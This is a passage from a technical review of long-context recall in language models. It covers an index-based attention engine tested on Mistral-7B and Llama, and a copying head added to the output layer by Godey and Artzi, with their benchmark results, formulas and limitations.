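| All (13) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 75.5 |

For Llama, the engine did better when the question contained the words that identified the answer, probably because it removed most of the competing text. It did much worse on linked variables, where each step depends on the one before. An index can look up words in the question, but not words the model has yet to work out. Finding the most common words requires the whole text, which the engine does not load.

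Oskin tested linked facts directly with two-hop questions. Each question named an item, a sentence in the recent window linked that item to another word, and a distant sentence gave the code for that word. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B answered 66 of 100 questions correctly with the engine and 91 with full attention, while Llama answered 87 and 94. At 128,000 tokens, Llama answered 92 correctly with either method.

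Mistral's errors seem to begin with the connecting word. It wrote that word in 95 of 100 answers with full attention but in only 73 with the engine. With only the recent window and no retrieval, it wrote the word in 75, so most of this loss came from limiting the model's attention, not from the loaded text. Llama's results are harder to explain because it often gave the right code without writing the connecting word.

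The extra text that fills the loaded space can also cause errors. In a 32,000-token document, it covers about two thirds of the distant text, so the loaded space usually contains passages that resemble the right one, even if the engine did not select them. When Mistral-7B had to name a described item and then give its code, the full engine succeeded in 36 of 81 trials, while a test version that loaded only the selected sentences succeeded in 51. Keeping the similar passages out of the full engine raised its result to 45, so they explain much of the difference.

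Small numerical errors caused a less obvious failure. The engine must keep the attention sink close to the recent window, so an early version repeatedly rotated the sink's key as the window moved through the text. Each rotation added a small rounding error. After a million tokens and about 8,100 rotations, the key no longer pointed in the right direction, and Mistral-7B found the code in only 9 of 16 documents. When Oskin calculated each new position from the original key instead, the model found the code in all 16.

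At 128,000 tokens, the engine reads a document 1.85 times as fast as standard software with full attention and generates text about 1.65 times as fast. On a single high-end graphics processor, it can read a million tokens in about two minutes. The main drawback is that the stored keys and values take up about 130 GiB of ordinary memory. In tests with Mistral-7B, keeping only the 28 slowest rotary pairs of each key and storing all numbers in four bits reduced this memory to less than a quarter without losing any codes, but the engine does not yet use this compression.

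Like any word index, the engine can find a passage only if the passage shares a rare word with the question or the model first names what the question describes. Oskin tested only two models of similar size and did not compare the engine on the same items with other systems that retrieve stored keys and values.

### Adding a pointer to the output

The other methods change how attention finds distant text, but the model must still turn what it finds into a score for the right token. Godey and Artzi add a copying head next to the normal output. It compares a query from the current position with a key from every position in the context, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha(\tau)$. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on the positions $\tau$ where $v$ occurs:

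$$p_{\text{copy}}(v)=\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha(\tau)$$

The model mixes this with its usual prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-s)$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the normal output gives to a special copy token, which only switches the copying head on, and $s$ is the weight that the copying head puts on its own attention sink. A high $s$ switches the head off again when the context contains nothing suitable to copy.

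Suppose the letter has reached "late delivery of the" and the normal output gives "pumps" a probability of 2 percent. If $c$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.1, then $\lambda$ is 0.81. If 95 percent of the copying weight is on "pumps" in the contract, the final probability of "pumps" is $0.19\times0.02+0.81\times0.95$, or about 77 percent.

The keys come from the model's last layer, so each can encode both the token to copy and the text before it. The copying head does not rotate its queries and keys by position, so distance does not directly affect its scores.

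Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying head. They then hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the length of the training texts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the largest models.

| Attention in the rest of the model | Standard model | With copying head |
|---|---|---|
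| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Mixture of full and sliding-window layers | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| Sliding windows of 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The model with the shortest reach in its ordinary layers had the best recall once it had a copying head. Full attention probably did worse because it works poorly beyond the lengths seen in training, and the copying head depends on the vectors that the full-attention layers produce. Sliding windows always cover the same short distances, so longer texts do not cause the same problem.

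On harder tasks, the sliding-window model with a copying head still did worse than the standard model with full attention. On RULER at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the copying head raised the sliding-window model's average from 7.9 to 29.2, while the standard model scored 33.6. The full-attention model with a copying head scored 39.6. Copying a number from distinctive surroundings is evidently much easier than most RULER tasks.

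Another experiment tested whether the head could find information that the rest of the model could not access. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned the models to answer questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, but processed each paragraph separately and blocked all attention from the question to the paragraphs, so only the copying head connected them. With five irrelevant paragraphs, the models kept 90 to 97 percent of the accuracy they had with normal access. With 500, they answered 34 to 38 percent of the questions exactly right. A standard model that could access the paragraphs only through its last layer's keys and values answered 14 percent correctly, no better than a model given no paragraphs.

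The copying head also seems to take over work from induction heads. In sequences where 64 random tokens appeared twice, models with the new head had four heads that met Godey and Artzi's threshold for induction, while standard models had 13 to 15 but copied less well. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard full-attention model had a surprisal of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 nats of a random guess over the whole vocabulary. The version with the copying head predicted the second copy almost perfectly. These results suggest that standard models find copying difficult partly because they have to turn attention into output. The researchers did not remove the four remaining induction heads to test whether copying still depends on them.

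A better training signal seems to explain much of the improvement. In a standard model, the error signal for tens of thousands of vocabulary tokens passes back through a much smaller vector and loses over 99 percent of its magnitude. The copying head has far fewer scores, one per position in the context, so more of the signal survives. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying head's error signal from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, and so have a vocabulary of only 257, did not benefit. The head also improved predictions of tokens that the model did not copy.

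This makes the copying head less suitable as an addition to a finished model, because much of its benefit comes from changing how the other layers learn. In a new model with 1.7 billion parameters, it added only 0.5 percent to the parameters and about 3 percent to the computation. It stores one key per token for the whole context, but the sliding-window version still matched a standard full-attention model's predictions with a twelfth of the memory at 4,000 tokens.

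The copying head selects one token at a time, so it could still copy from the wrong place in repetitive text such as a server log. Godey and Artzi suggest extending the method to copy whole spans. They have not tested the current method on models above 1.7 billion parameters.
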